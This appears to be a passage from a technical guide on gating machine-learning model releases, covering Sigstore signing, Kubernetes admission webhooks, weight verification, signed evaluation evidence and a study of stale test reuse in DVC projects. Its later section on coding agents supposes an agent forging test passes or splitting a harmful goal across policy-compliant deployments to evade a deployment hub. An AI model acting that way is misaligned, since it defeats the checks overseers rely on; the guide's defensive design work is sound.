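5. Rekor, a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, records the signature and the certificate. The entry shows that the signature dates from before the certificate expired. The retailer can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it did not make.
6. The signing program saves the list, signature and certificate in a separate file and leaves the model's own files as they were.

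The machine that checks the model runs a command like this one:

```sh
model_signing verify support-agent-v42/ \
  --signature support-agent-v42.sig \
  --identity "release-pipeline@retailer.example" \
  --identity_provider "$LOGIN_SERVICE"
```

According to the package description of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the program first checks the signature on the list of digests, then hashes the model's files again and compares the results with that list. The `--identity` option, which specifies the expected signer, is as important as these checks because anyone with an account at a supported identity provider can get a certificate from the public Sigstore service. Without an expected identity, a valid signature shows only that somebody signed the model.

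Some publishers already sign this way. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, so a retailer that builds on one of them can check it before training it further. Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners about Sigstore and found that it eased old problems with managing keys. The interviewees still had trouble fitting it into existing systems, and some worried about privacy because a public log can reveal who signed something and when. A company can run a private Sigstore instance instead.

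Like the signature on a manifest, a valid model signature proves that someone in control of the expected identity signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the model is safe, and a reviewer can't establish that by reading the files either. OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast with one of OMS's developers, notes that nobody can find malware in a model simply by looking at its weights.

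A signature also doesn't show that a model is the right one. Suppose the retailer replaced version 40 of the agent because it gave out customers' addresses. Version 40's signature is still valid, so an attacker who controls the storage bucket could put the old files and signature where version 42 should be, and the command above would accept them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) therefore proposes that the policy name the signer, the expected model and, where possible, its version. A policy that names the exact digest is stricter, but someone has to update it for every release.

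### Admission to the cluster

Kubernetes can refuse a workload through admission control. Kubernetes defines an admission controller as code that intercepts a request to the cluster's central server, called the API server. It acts after the server has checked who is asking and what they are allowed to do, but before the server stores anything. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains that administrators can send selected create, update or delete requests to a separate checking service, called a webhook. A mutating webhook can edit a request, while a validating webhook can only accept or refuse it.

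To start version 42, the deployment system sends Kubernetes a request to create a pod, a group of containers that run together, identifying the pod's image by its digest. The API server confirms that the deployment system may create pods in the support agent's namespace (its part of the cluster), then sends the request to the retailer's validating webhook. The webhook looks up the policy for that namespace, fetches the image's signature, and confirms that the signature covers this digest and comes from the release pipeline. If any of these steps fails, the webhook rejects the request, the API server doesn't store the pod, and no machine starts it. The webhook also rejects the request from the developer in a hurry, even if that developer has full permission to create pods.

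The webhook receives only the kinds of request the administrator has chosen. If the retailer keeps the system prompt in a separate configuration object, a developer may be able to change a running agent's prompt without creating a pod. The administrator has to send changes to that object through the webhook as well, or build the prompt into the signed image.

Google's internal version of this check covers configuration by default. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how Google controls what runs on Borg, its internal equivalent of Kubernetes. Every service has a policy, and changing the policy requires a code review. The default policy requires that Google can trace the program to its source code, and that both the code and the configuration come from Google's repository, where changes normally need a second engineer's approval. An engineer therefore can't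 change a command-line setting at launch without a review.

When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller uses the checking system, BAB, to check whether the job meets the policy. The controller must do this before it issues the certificate that the job uses to prove its identity to other Google services. The check applies even if the person or program making the request has permission to deploy.

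The retailer could likewise give the payment system's key only to pods that pass admission. Then a copy of the agent that someone starts on a laptop could not issue refunds.

BAB also checks running jobs at least once a day, because a policy may have changed since a job started. If a job no longer complies, BAB notifies the service's owners, who have to resolve the problem. Services that don't handle sensitive data can have looser policies, or none. Google says human review before deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of machine-learning code, and that it uses other, unspecified controls there. The document is therefore better evidence for gating code and configuration than for gating weights. It is also Google's account of its own system, and it gives no figures on how many jobs BAB has stopped.

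### Weights that arrive after admission

A webhook can check a container image because the request identifies it, but the weights are often not in the image. In KServe, a common open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes, a helper program called the storage initializer usually downloads the weights when the pod starts, after all admission checks have finished. If an attacker has replaced the files in the storage bucket, the webhook still approves the pod because its image is unchanged, and the serving engine then loads the attacker's weights.

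Kliukovkin compared four ways to deliver a model in KServe and timed three of them on a single-machine cluster. The test files were 2, 14 and 140 GB, the sizes of typical models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the median time to the server's first prediction with the 140 GB files.

| How the weights arrive | Can admission control verify them? | First start | Later start on the same machine |
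|---|---|---|---|
| In a container image that runs beside the server | Yes | 77 minutes | 16 seconds |
| In an image that Kubernetes attaches as a read-only volume | Yes | 76 minutes | 12 seconds |
| In an image that the storage initializer downloads | No | Not measured | Not measured |
| As files from a storage bucket | No | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |

With the first two methods, which admission control can verify, the request identifies the image that holds the weights, and Kubernetes keeps a copy of that image on the machine for later starts. The first start takes about twice as long as a bucket download because the container software writes the data to disk and then unpacks it into a second copy. Later starts are much faster than a bucket download, which helps services that often add and remove replicas.

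Read-only image volumes became a stable feature only in Kubernetes 1.36, and the common signature-checking webhooks need custom configuration to detect them. The timings come from synthetic files on one machine with local storage. Kliukovkin wrote the code for two of the four methods, although he has published his data and test programs. The times would differ on faster disks, but reusing a local copy should still be faster than downloading 140 GB again.

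For teams that keep their weights in a bucket, Kliukovkin has proposed a check in KServe's storage initializer, the last component that handles every downloaded byte. The check would compare the files with an expected digest, verify an OMS signature, or both. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when he wrote, so teams could not yet use it.

The proposed check has two modes. Enforce mode fails closed, so the pod does not start if the digest or signature is wrong, the signature is missing, or the verifier crashes. In warn mode, the pod starts anyway, and KServe records the problem in a status field, an event and a metric.

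Kliukovkin says warn mode gives no integrity guarantee and should be only a temporary step for existing systems. By the time someone read the warning, the tampered agent would already be answering customers and perhaps issuing refunds. In his design, only a cluster administrator could change the setting, so a team could not switch its own namespace from enforce to warn.

Warnings help a team find out what a new rule would break. Lees and Chuvakin report that Google first ran its checks in a dry-run mode, which revealed problems such as outdated software. The operations team then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually monitors only briefly, to make sure the rules are correct, and then enforces them.

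### Checking the bytes before loading them

The serving engine can make its own check when it reads the weights. It needs to do this before deserialisation, the step that turns the stored file back into a model, because some model formats can contain code as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, for example, can run commands during deserialisation.

*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a small Python library that follows this order. When a team saves a model, the library writes a separate record with the file's size and SHA-256 digest, the Python version, and the versions of relevant libraries. When the team loads the model, the library checks the size and digest and compares the software versions before deserialising the file. A wrong digest stops the load. A changed library version produces a warning by default, though the team can make it an error.

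A library update may change how a model behaves without changing its weights file, so a signature on the weights cannot detect the update, but the version check can. In 14 controlled tests, Modelstamp reported the relevant library changes and ignored the irrelevant ones. However, it tracks only nine packages and does not fully record graphics drivers or hardware.

Modelstamp can also authenticate its record with a secret key that the saver and the loader share. For a release gate, this is weaker than a public-key signature because every machine that can check a record can also forge one. An attacker who stole the key from one serving machine could approve a tampered model for all the others.

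Checking every byte takes time. In Dhekne's tests, verification took 0.03 seconds for a 10 MiB file and 3.3 seconds for 1 GiB. At that rate, verifying the support agent's 140 GB would take about seven minutes, which is a long wait if the retailer needs more copies of the agent during a sale.

How much time hashing adds depends largely on when it happens. In Kliukovkin's tests, downloading 140 GB took 2,220 seconds. Hashing the data as it arrived changed this by less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash faster than the disk and network could deliver. Hashing the files after the download raised the total by 53%, to 3,407 seconds, because the files were too large to stay in memory and the program had to read them all from disk again. The disk could read only 125 MiB per second, and at that rate 140 GB takes about 18 minutes. A faster disk would reduce the added time. These figures exclude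 signature verification, which Kliukovkin did not time, but which does not take longer for larger models.

If the weights are already on the machine, it's too late to hash them during the download, but a graphics processor (GPU) can speed up the hashing. Ordinary SHA-256 works through a file in order because each step needs the result of the one before. A Merkle tree instead divides the data into blocks and hashes them separately, so a GPU can work on thousands at once. It then hashes the digests in pairs until one remains.

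*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) used this method on models already in GPU memory. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, depending on the algorithm. The fastest GPU version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU in most tests. The speedup was smaller for SHA-256, at most about 50-fold on any GPU tested, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The method needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL.

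A Merkle tree produces a different digest from an ordinary hash of the same file, so the signer and the verifier must use the same method. Gan and Ghodsi's software runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, and they tested nothing near the size of a 70-billion-parameter model. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose a similar approach for Intel GPUs and claim that it cuts the time to check a typical 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. A model of that size may not fit in one GPU's memory, so their design can also hash it in pieces.

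### The gap between check and use

A model can change after it passes a check and before the server uses it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. For example, the webhook may look up the label "production" and find version 42. If someone moves the label before the server downloads the model, the server will get a version that the webhook did not check.

Pinning by digest closes this gap, because moving the label has no effect if the request contains the digest of version 42. Container software computes an image's digest when downloading it and rejects the image if that digest differs from the requested one. A storage bucket doesn't make this check itself, so the storage initializer or the serving engine has to compare the digests.

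The files can still change on the production machine. In Kliukovkin's design, the storage initializer checks the weights once and puts them on a disk volume that the pod's containers share. The serving engine can only read the volume, but another container in the same pod might be able to write to it. If only the serving engine crashes and restarts, Kubernetes does not run the storage initializer again, so the engine loads the files on the volume without a new check. A check in the serving engine would run at every restart.

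Even a check at load can let an unverified model through. Spoczynski and Melara's sample code for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, hashes a model file, then tells PyTorch to load the model from the same path. PyTorch opens the file again, so someone could swap it between the two reads. The sample code also fails open, marking the file as verified when the caller has supplied no keys to check it against.

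A safer method is to read the file into memory once, hash those bytes, and load the model from them. If the model is too large for this, the engine can hash each piece on its way to the GPU and answer no requests until the final digest matches. This works only with formats that can't run code, such as safetensors, because the engine processes most of the file before verifying it.

Gan and Ghodsi narrow the gap further by hashing the weights in GPU memory, where the model will use them. Someone could still alter the weights there after the check. Spoczynski and Melara hope to prevent this with hardware that isolates the GPU's memory from the rest of the machine, but that part of their design depends on features that Intel had not yet released.

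### When the verifier is down

Each of these gates adds a service that can break. Kubernetes lets an administrator choose whether to reject a request (`Fail`) or allow it (`Ignore`) when a webhook does not respond.

A serious argument for `Ignore` is that a crashed webhook can otherwise block its own recovery. A lesson on Kubernetes by iximiuz Labs describes a webhook that covers everything in the cluster, including itself. When it crashes, Kubernetes has to create a replacement pod, but the crashed webhook must approve that request, so the cluster is stuck. Cisco likewise warns that a single failed webhook request can stop Kubernetes' own components from starting and bring down the whole cluster. The lesson concludes that most policy checks should fail open, because missing a check during a rare outage does less harm than freezing every change.

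Some software follows this advice by default. KEDA, a tool that scales workloads up and down, sets its webhooks to `Ignore` unless the administrator changes the setting, according to *Admission Webhooks* in its version 2.12 documentation. An attacker could easily defeat a release gate with the same default by overloading the verifier and deploying a tampered model while it was down.

Webhooks that cover too much are the main way a cluster gets frozen. The retailer can use `Fail` for the support agent's namespace and exclude Kubernetes' own components and the webhook itself. If the verifier then crashes, copies of the agent that are already running will keep answering customers, because admission control acts only on new requests. However, the retailer will not be able to release a new version, add copies during a busy hour, or replace a copy that was on a failed machine.

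Running several copies of the verifier makes this less likely, as does keeping signatures and public keys inside the cluster so that checks do not depend on an outside service. The verifier's results could also be kept in a small store that stays available when the verifier is down. If version 42 passed this morning, the cluster could then start another copy this afternoon without checking the signature again. Kliukovkin leaves open whether to cache results this way but insists that any stored result be filed under the model's digest, never its address, because the files at an address can change. A stored pass also needs an expiry date, in case the retailer withdraws its approval of version 42.

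Google lets engineers use its emergency procedure when a failure in BAB, its checker, blocks a deployment. The engineer has to give a reason, and BAB notifies the central security team. Under `Ignore`, the deployment would go through without anyone deciding to allow it.

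## Signed evidence that a release passed its checks

A signature from the release pipeline shows that the pipeline approved version 42 of the support agent, but the approval is only as reliable as the test results behind it. In the examples so far, the record of those results was a green tick on a pull request or an empty file named after the manifest's digest. Neither shows who ran the tests, what limit applied or how old the result is.

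### What a green tick leaves out

To determine whether a required check allows a merge, GitHub uses the check's name, its state, the commit and, if the administrator has named one, the expected app. If someone cuts the refund evaluation from its usual 500 test prompts to 20, a pass still produces the same tick.

A tick can also appear when no test has run. If the evaluation job depends on a setup job and the setup fails, GitHub skips the evaluation, and the skipped job may not block the merge. CircleCI, which sells a CI service, has fixed a similar problem. According to its *GitHub App Integration* notice, the company no longer reports skipped jobs to GitHub, so a required check has to run and pass before anyone can merge.

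GitHub also archives the data behind its checks after 400 days and deletes it 10 days later. If a regulator asks in two years why the retailer released version 42, the retailer will need its own record.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software between source code and user, advises against relying on ticks, even when a team's permissions are meant to leave no other route to production. One of its guiding principles is that organisations rarely get such permissions right and keep them right, so a gate should require an explicit signed statement about each artefact.

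### Six conditions for a valid record

Signed statements are also useful for saving time. If the refund evaluation takes six hours, the retailer will want to reuse yesterday's result when today's change cannot affect it. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out when that is acceptable. In their design, a written policy defines each check by the inputs it depends on, the maximum age of its results and the keys that may sign them. Each run of a check produces an evidence record. For the refund evaluation, it might look like this:

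```yaml
check:           refund-safety
definition:      sha256:3be8...   # inputs, maximum age, allowed signers
context:         sha256:90d1...   # serves customers, can spend money
inputs:
  weights:       sha256:9f2c...
  adapter:       sha256:41b7...
  chat_template: sha256:7ad1...
  system_prompt: sha256:e85b...
  issue_refund:  sha256:5d2a...
  permissions:   sha256:a17f...
  test_prompts:  sha256:c4d7...
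measurement:     0.012            # refunds without a valid approval
status:          pass
executed:        2026-10-05T09:00Z
signed_by:       evaluation-service
```

The gate accepts this record for version 42 only if it meets six conditions:

1. The signature comes from a key that the policy allows for this check. The retailer's policy allows only the evaluation service to sign refund results. If the developer runs the tests on a workstation and signs the result, the signature is genuine but the gate rejects the record.
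2. The check's definition has not changed since the test. If the safety team adds the output filter to the list of inputs, older refund records stop counting. Records from the privacy test still count, because each record carries the digest of its own check's definition and not of the whole policy.
3. The deployment context is the same. Perhaps the retailer first gave the agent to its own staff, who could spot a wrong refund. A pass for that use does not count for an agent that talks to customers.
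4. The record lists exactly the inputs in the definition, and each digest matches the release. Last month's record has no refund tool in it. A record from before someone raised the refund limit has the wrong digest for the permissions file.
5. The record is no older than the maximum age. With a limit of 30 days, a test from 5 October counts until 4 November.
6. The status is a pass.

One valid record is not enough for a release. Each release belongs to a risk tier, and the policy lists the mandatory checks for each tier. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's rule for a release *a* in tier *r* at time *t* is:

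> *a* may go live ⇔ *a* was built under the active policy, and for every check *k* in *M*(*r*) there is a record for *k* that is valid for *a* at time *t*

Here *M*(*r*) is the set of mandatory checks for that tier. The developer could try to avoid the refund test by describing the agent as a low-risk search tool. To prevent this, the prototype also makes risk classification a mandatory check, and the record of that check contains the digest of the deployment context. Changing the description changes the digest, so it no longer matches the one in the record.

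The paper's definition of a check leaves out the limit for passing. If the retailer tightens its limit from 5% to 2% of refunds, a record that passed at 4% could still count as a pass. The retailer should therefore put the limit and the code that scores the answers in the definition, or list the files that contain them among the inputs.

### in-toto and SLSA

The retailer can keep these records in an existing format, that of in-toto, an open-source framework for recording who did what to a piece of software before its release. As in-toto's *Getting started* page explains, the project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps and the people or systems authorised to perform each one. Whenever one of them completes a step, in-toto creates a "link" file that records the command and the files involved. A verifier can then compare the links with the layout. For the support agent, it could confirm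 that the evaluated weights are the ones that training produced. *In-Toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the framework, assessed it against 30 past attacks on software supply chains.

The project later added a general format for attestations. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, an attestation contains a list of artefacts with their digests, a label for the type of claim, and the claim itself. The ready-made type for test results has fields for the overall result, the configuration, and the tests that passed, failed or gave a warning. It has no field for the deployment context or a maximum age, so the retailer would have to add them. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla suggest putting the artefacts' digests in the first part of the attestation, and the measurement, the passing rule, and the digests of the definition and context in the claim.

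SLSA uses the same format for provenance, a statement of where, when and how someone built an artefact. SLSA's *Build* page defines three levels of protection. At level 1, provenance exists but is easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs it. Level 3 also requires that builds cannot influence each other and that no build step can access the signing key.

Level 3 is also a good standard for an evaluation service. The refund evaluation runs code from the developer's pull request, including the new tool. If that code could read the evaluation service's key, a developer or coding agent could sign a pass for any release.

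SLSA also defines a shorter attestation for the outcome of a policy check. Its required fields, listed in *Verification summary*, include the artefact, the verifier, the time, the policy and the result. The registry's gate could examine all the evidence for version 42 once and sign a summary, and the cluster's webhook would then need to check only the summary. The summary has a time but no expiry date, so the webhook needs its own age limit. SLSA requires anyone who relies on a summary to accept only particular pairs of signer and verifier. Otherwise, a genuine key from one system could be used to sign a summary of another system's checks.

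For build provenance, SLSA recommends that removing an optional field should never turn a refusal into an approval. A gate that verifies a signature only when one is present does not follow this recommendation.

Provenance, like a signature, can't show that the agent is safe. It also may not list everything that went into the build, because even at level 3, SLSA requires only a "best effort" at recording dependencies.

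### Choosing the tests and judging the results

In Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's design, a program called the planner decides which checks to run again and which earlier results to reuse. It compares the new release with the previous one, then runs each mandatory check if its listed inputs have changed, it has no valid record, or an event in production has triggered it. If something has changed that no check lists as an input, the planner runs them all.

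Planners have bugs. Suppose a mistyped folder name makes the retailer's planner overlook changes to tools. When the developer adds the refund tool, the planner schedules only a spelling check on the help pages. That check passes, so a gate that only requires all scheduled jobs to pass will release the agent.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate takes the list of mandatory checks from the policy and looks for a valid record of each, without ever reading the planner's output. It will find no refund record that covers the new tool, so it will block the release. A faulty planner can therefore cause unnecessary tests or a blocked release, but it cannot get an untested agent through. The retailer can also let developers, or even a coding agent, improve the planner, because only the gate, the policy and the signing keys need strict protection.

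A prototype built to test the design had nine checks, three risk tiers and a separate signing key for each check. It was compared with two simpler gates. One trusted the planner, like a CI pipeline that promotes a release when all its jobs pass. The other required a signed pass for every mandatory check and a release built under the active policy, but it did not verify who had signed each pass or which deployment and artefact version the pass was for.

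All three gates released two legitimate candidates and blocked one that had honestly failed a test. They differed on nine faults and manipulations:

| What goes wrong | Gate that trusts the planner | Gate that checks signatures | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skips a fairness test after the data changes | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Someone reuses evidence from another deployment | Released | Released | Blocked |
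| Someone edits a failed privacy result into a pass | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| The model team signs its own robustness result | Released | Released | Blocked |
| The evidence has expired | Blocked | Released | Blocked |
| The policy changes before release | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| A team claims a lower risk tier | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Nobody has run a mandatory check | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
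| A test depends on a changed file that its definition omits | Released | Released | Released |
| Total blocked | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The planner-trusting gate owes its one success to the planner, which noticed the expired evidence and ran the test again. The new run failed.

The eight-out-of-nine result shows that the gate's logic works as intended, but it doesn't estimate how many real manipulations the gate would stop, because the same people wrote the gate and the scenarios. The tests also assume that nobody has stolen a signing key and that the evaluation service reports its results honestly.

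Verification is fast enough to be practical. In almost every run on a laptop, the gate verified nine records in less than half a millisecond and 1,000 in 45 milliseconds.

### The input that nobody listed

All three gates missed the last fault in the table. In that scenario, a fairness test compares results across groups of people, which are defined in a separate file. Someone changes the definitions, but the policy does not list that file among the test's inputs, so the stored record still meets all six conditions even though the test used the old groups.

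The retailer could easily make the same mistake. For example, its refund evaluation might call a small script, `approvals.py`, to decide whether an approval is valid. The script accepts any text in the approval field until a colleague corrects it to require a manager's ID. The agent might fail under the corrected script, but its old pass still counts because the policy doesn't list the script.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla prove that reusing records gives the same decision as running every test again if four conditions hold. The list of inputs must include everything that can change the result. The gate must be able to compare each input exactly, normally by its digest. The test must give the same answer whenever its inputs are the same, or, if its results vary, both approaches must apply the same statistical rule to them. The gate must also apply the release rule correctly. The gate cannot confirm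 that the list of inputs is complete, because it only has the list.

### How often the lists are wrong

To find out how common such omissions are, the study looked at Data Version Control (DVC), an open-source tool for machine-learning pipelines. Each DVC project has a file that lists the pipeline's stages, such as preparing data, training and evaluation. For each stage, the file lists the command, inputs, parameters and outputs. When a developer runs the pipeline, DVC repeats a stage only if something listed for that stage has changed or an earlier stage has produced new output. These lists make a good test case because developers wrote them for everyday use.

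The study replayed the histories of 714 public projects, a total of 38,083 commits. Each stage stood for a check, and its output for the evidence. At every commit, a program worked out which stages DVC would repeat. It then checked this against a list of files, built by analysing the code that each stage runs. The list included the stage's own script, every project file that the script imports, directly or through other files, and the settings files whose names appear in the code. The program ignored changes to comments and formatting. It counted a stale reuse whenever DVC would have kept a result even though something on the list had changed.

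Reuse would have let DVC skip 83.4% of stage runs, and in 71% of commits it would have run nothing. But 3.3% of commits (95% interval 2.4% to 4.5%) involved at least one stale reuse. Stale reuses were concentrated in 218 projects (31%), and the median project had none.

These figures understate how incomplete the lists were. In the latest version of each project, 54% of the stages that run Python code left at least one code file they use off their lists, and 6% left off their own main script. This usually did no harm, because the missing file rarely changed on its own.

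Stale reuse was most common in evaluation stages. Of the evaluation results that DVC would have reused, 4.9% were stale, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. Evaluation stages made up 15% of all stages in the replay but 29% of the stale reuses. These categories are approximate because stages were sorted by words such as "eval" or "score" in their names and commands. Stale reuse of stages that record metrics or plots occurred in 0.9% of commits.

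A changed file does not always change a result, so 40 randomly chosen cases were examined by hand. In 36 of them, the stage did depend on the missing file; the other four were errors by the analysis program. Of those 36, the change plausibly affected the output in 14, including one where the system prompt for language-model agents in a benchmark had been rewritten. In the other 22 it made no difference, typically because someone had added a function that the stage didn't use. Combining this audit with the replay gives an estimate that about 1.2% of commits reused a result that was plausibly wrong.

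They also tried to rerun some of the affected stages before and after the change, but this produced little evidence because only three of 40 cases gave a clean comparison. The output differed in one of the three, a project that predicts which customers will leave. A commit had added 13 features to the list in a settings file, and DVC would have kept the old data table. Many of the other cases failed because a data file or software package was missing, so their lists were incomplete in other ways too.

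### The Cook County valuation model

In one of the 714 projects, the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois publishes the pipeline for the model that produces its initial estimates of home values, which help to set property taxes. Until August 2024, the pipeline's DVC file listed the data and parameters for each stage but not the scripts that the stages run.

In January 2024, a developer corrected one line of the evaluation script. The old line capped estimated values at 1 before the script calculated its fairness statistics, and the new line made 1 the minimum. The statistics measure how evenly the office values homes and whether it treats cheap and expensive ones alike. Because the script was not one of the listed inputs, DVC would have kept the old statistics after the correction, and a gate that compared only those inputs would have accepted them.

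Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, when the maintainers added the scripts to the list, and in none of the 141 commits that followed. The drop is partly a result of the method, since the analysis looks for unlisted scripts and the office had just listed them. It's more telling that the maintainers made the same fix on their own. The replay shows what DVC would have done by default, but someone may have forced a full run, so it doesn't show that the office ever relied on an outdated figure.

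### Completing the list automatically

The assessor's office corrected its list by hand, but a program can do most of this work. The authors used the replay to compare five rules for deciding what to run again:

| Rule | Stage runs carried out | Commits with stale reuse | Same, if changed software packages count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Trust the developers' list | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
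| Add all imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Add imported code and package lists | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Run everything if an unlisted file changes | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding the imported code is clearly worthwhile because it removed most of the stale reuse while adding less than two percentage points of work. The last rule is the planner's own safeguard, and it added a lot of work because many commits change a file that no stage lists.

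The remaining 0.4% under the third rule came from settings that the code reads from a file by name, which an import search does not find. Language-model agents often keep their prompts and tool descriptions in such files, so an import search alone would miss more for them. The retailer could also record which files the evaluation opens while it runs and add those to the list. The paper suggests this as a next step but does not test it.

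The figures also need care because the projects are not typical of industry. Many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments, and only 22 of the 714 had five or more stars on GitHub. A company may also test again between a commit and a release. On the other hand, the analysis cannot detect data outside the project or files whose names the code builds as it runs, so it probably missed some stale reuse.

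### Running a sample of tests again

Another way to find a missing input is to repeat some tests that the gate would otherwise skip and compare the new results with the stored ones. Suppose the retailer repeats each reused test with probability ρ. If an unlisted file has changed the true result, the chance that the retailer fails to notice through *n* releases is:

> (1 − ρ)ⁿ

With ρ = 10% and 20 releases, this chance is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Repeating 5% of tests raises it to 36%, and repeating 20% lowers it to about 1%. The formula holds if the retailer picks tests independently for each release and a repeated test always reveals the difference.

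The average delay matters as well as the 12% chance of missing the fault. With a 10% chance of catching the fault at each affected release, the retailer will on average discover it at the tenth, after nine have gone out with a stale result.

Sampling also works poorly as a repair method. A simulation on the replayed histories repeated 10% of reused stages and added each missing file to the list when it was found. This reduced the commits with stale reuse by only 22%, because developers kept adding new files without listing them. Switching a project to automatic import lists after the first missing file was found reduced them by 55%, and using automatic lists from the start reduced them by 87%. The first two figures assume that every stale input changes the output. If only 35% do, as in the audit, the reductions fall to 12% and 41%.

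### A third answer for incomplete evidence

The retailer can retest its own releases, but it may have no evidence for something it downloads. For example, the developer might find an adapter on a public model hub that makes the agent better at handling complaints, but nobody has signed it and its format allows it to run code when loaded.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines*, the position paper whose gate can allow, quarantine or block an artefact, gives a similar example involving a downloaded checkpoint and tokenizer. The gate applies its rules on file formats, then scans the files for hidden code. The evidence is insufficient to approve them, so the gate quarantines them and writes a report listing the missing evidence, the scan results and ways to resolve the problem, such as converting the files to a safer format or obtaining a signature. If the organisation has a sandbox (an isolated machine for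 running untrusted software), it can load the model there. The gate would then block the files if the model made an unexpected network connection.

Quarantine keeps the adapter out of production, just as a block does. With quarantine, though, the developer knows what to do next and has less reason to look for a way around the gate.

The design requires evidence about training, including the data, code, software environment and hardware. It also requires evidence about the release, including the file format, any embedded code, scan results, a summary of evaluations and the permissions the model needs. Public adapters will rarely come with all of this, so a strict gate could quarantine many harmless artefacts, and reviewers might start approving them without much thought.

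It isn't known how often this would happen, because the paper has no results. Its planned evaluation would measure false alarms, delays and how many quarantine reports contain useful advice. It would also test the gate against compromised packages, malicious files from model hubs and models with hidden backdoors. The planned measure of coverage is generous, since it counts an attack step as covered if it triggers any of the gate's rules.

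### When an agent asks to deploy

A coding agent might add the refund tool and then try to deploy the result itself. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes letting it plan and write code freely while withholding the power to deploy. The model is the way society treats doctors. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a valid licence, a patient record and a check for drug interactions, each from a separate source. For a deployment, the procedure would be:

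1. The agent asks a central service, the hub, for permission to deploy. The hub replies with a random request number and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects the evidence from the CI system, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each of them signs its answer with its own key. The signature also covers the request number and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks that every signature is valid, that every answer carries this request number, that none has expired and that none is missing.
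4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the answers. In the paper's example, the tests must pass and cover at least 80% of the code, two people must have approved the change, no review comment can remain open, and the scanner must have found no serious vulnerability.
5. If the policy allows it, the hub deploys the release itself or gives the agent a signed permit for this one action. It records the decision in a log that reveals any later alteration.

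The agent carries the evidence but cannot forge it, because it has none of the signing keys. It also cannot reuse answers from an earlier deployment, because they have a different request number.

The sample answer from the CI system includes the request number, the test result and the code coverage, but no digest of the software it tested. Unless the request specifies the exact version, an agent could get a pass for one build and deploy another. The retailer should include the manifest's digest in the request and in every answer.

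Every answer must also include the new request number, so the evaluation service can't sign an answer before the agent asks. To spare the agent a six-hour wait, the service could run the refund evaluation in advance and store the evidence record. When the agent asks, the service would check that the record is still valid for this manifest and sign a fresh answer.

Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype but no measurements of how well it stops misbehaving agents or how much delay it adds. He accepts that it may take too much effort to use for routine actions. The design also depends on accurate evidence from other systems. If an attacker takes over the CI system, the hub will accept its signed claim that the tests passed, even if they failed. An agent with a harmful goal could also split the work into several deployments that each satisfy the policy. To address this, Salfeld-Nebgen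 recommends that humans review unusual patterns.

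## Turning a safety evaluation into a pass or a block

The retailer's evidence record for version 42 contains a measurement (1.2% of test refunds lacked a valid approval) and a status ("pass"). Signatures and digests protect both from tampering, but someone at the retailer wrote the rule that turns the measurement into the status. A poor rule can pass an unsafe agent even when every signature is valid.

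### From a test set to an exit code

An automated evaluation starts with a test set, such as 500 customer messages asking for refunds. A program sends each message to the agent, and a scorer decides whether the agent handled it correctly. The gate compares the overall score with a threshold and returns an exit code, as a Git hook does.

Red Hat, a software company, describes such a gate in *Add automated AI evaluations to your CI/CD pipeline* (2026), a guide to its evaluation service, EvalHub. The benchmarks and thresholds are stored on EvalHub's server in a "collection". The project's repository contains a short file, `eval.yaml`, with the collection's name and the model's address. When someone opens a pull request, a CI job runs two commands:

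```sh
evalhub health
evalhub eval run --config eval.yaml --wait --timeout 3600
```

The first command fails if the service is unreachable. The second starts the evaluation and waits up to an hour for it to finish. An exit code of 1 fails the job, which blocks the merge if the administrator has made the check required.

A developer can't lower the thresholds in the same pull request that adds the refund tool, because the thresholds are kept on the server. But the developer can still edit `eval.yaml` to select an easier collection or another model, so the gate should set the collection and the model. The sample job also runs only when the model, the prompts or `eval.yaml` change, so a new tool may not trigger it.

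The guide is unclear about what exit code 1 means, linking it to a failed job in one passage and to a model that misses the threshold in another. The difference matters because a job can run without errors and still produce a score below the threshold. Red Hat's *Evaluate LLMs with EvalHub* also lists a "partially failed" state. Before relying on the gate, the retailer should test it with an unsafe agent, an unreachable agent and a broken benchmark, and confirm that it blocks the release each time.

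### When a good average hides a bad score

Red Hat (2026), in *Understanding evaluation collections in EvalHub*, explains how EvalHub combines several benchmarks. Each has its own minimum score, but the deployment decision depends on a weighted average. The article's example is a gate for a general-purpose assistant, with an overall threshold of 55:

| What the benchmark tests | Score | Minimum | Weight |
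|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71.2 | 65 | 2 |
| Difficult reasoning | 58.3 | 55 | 1.5 |
| Advanced science | 22.1 | 25 | 0.5 |
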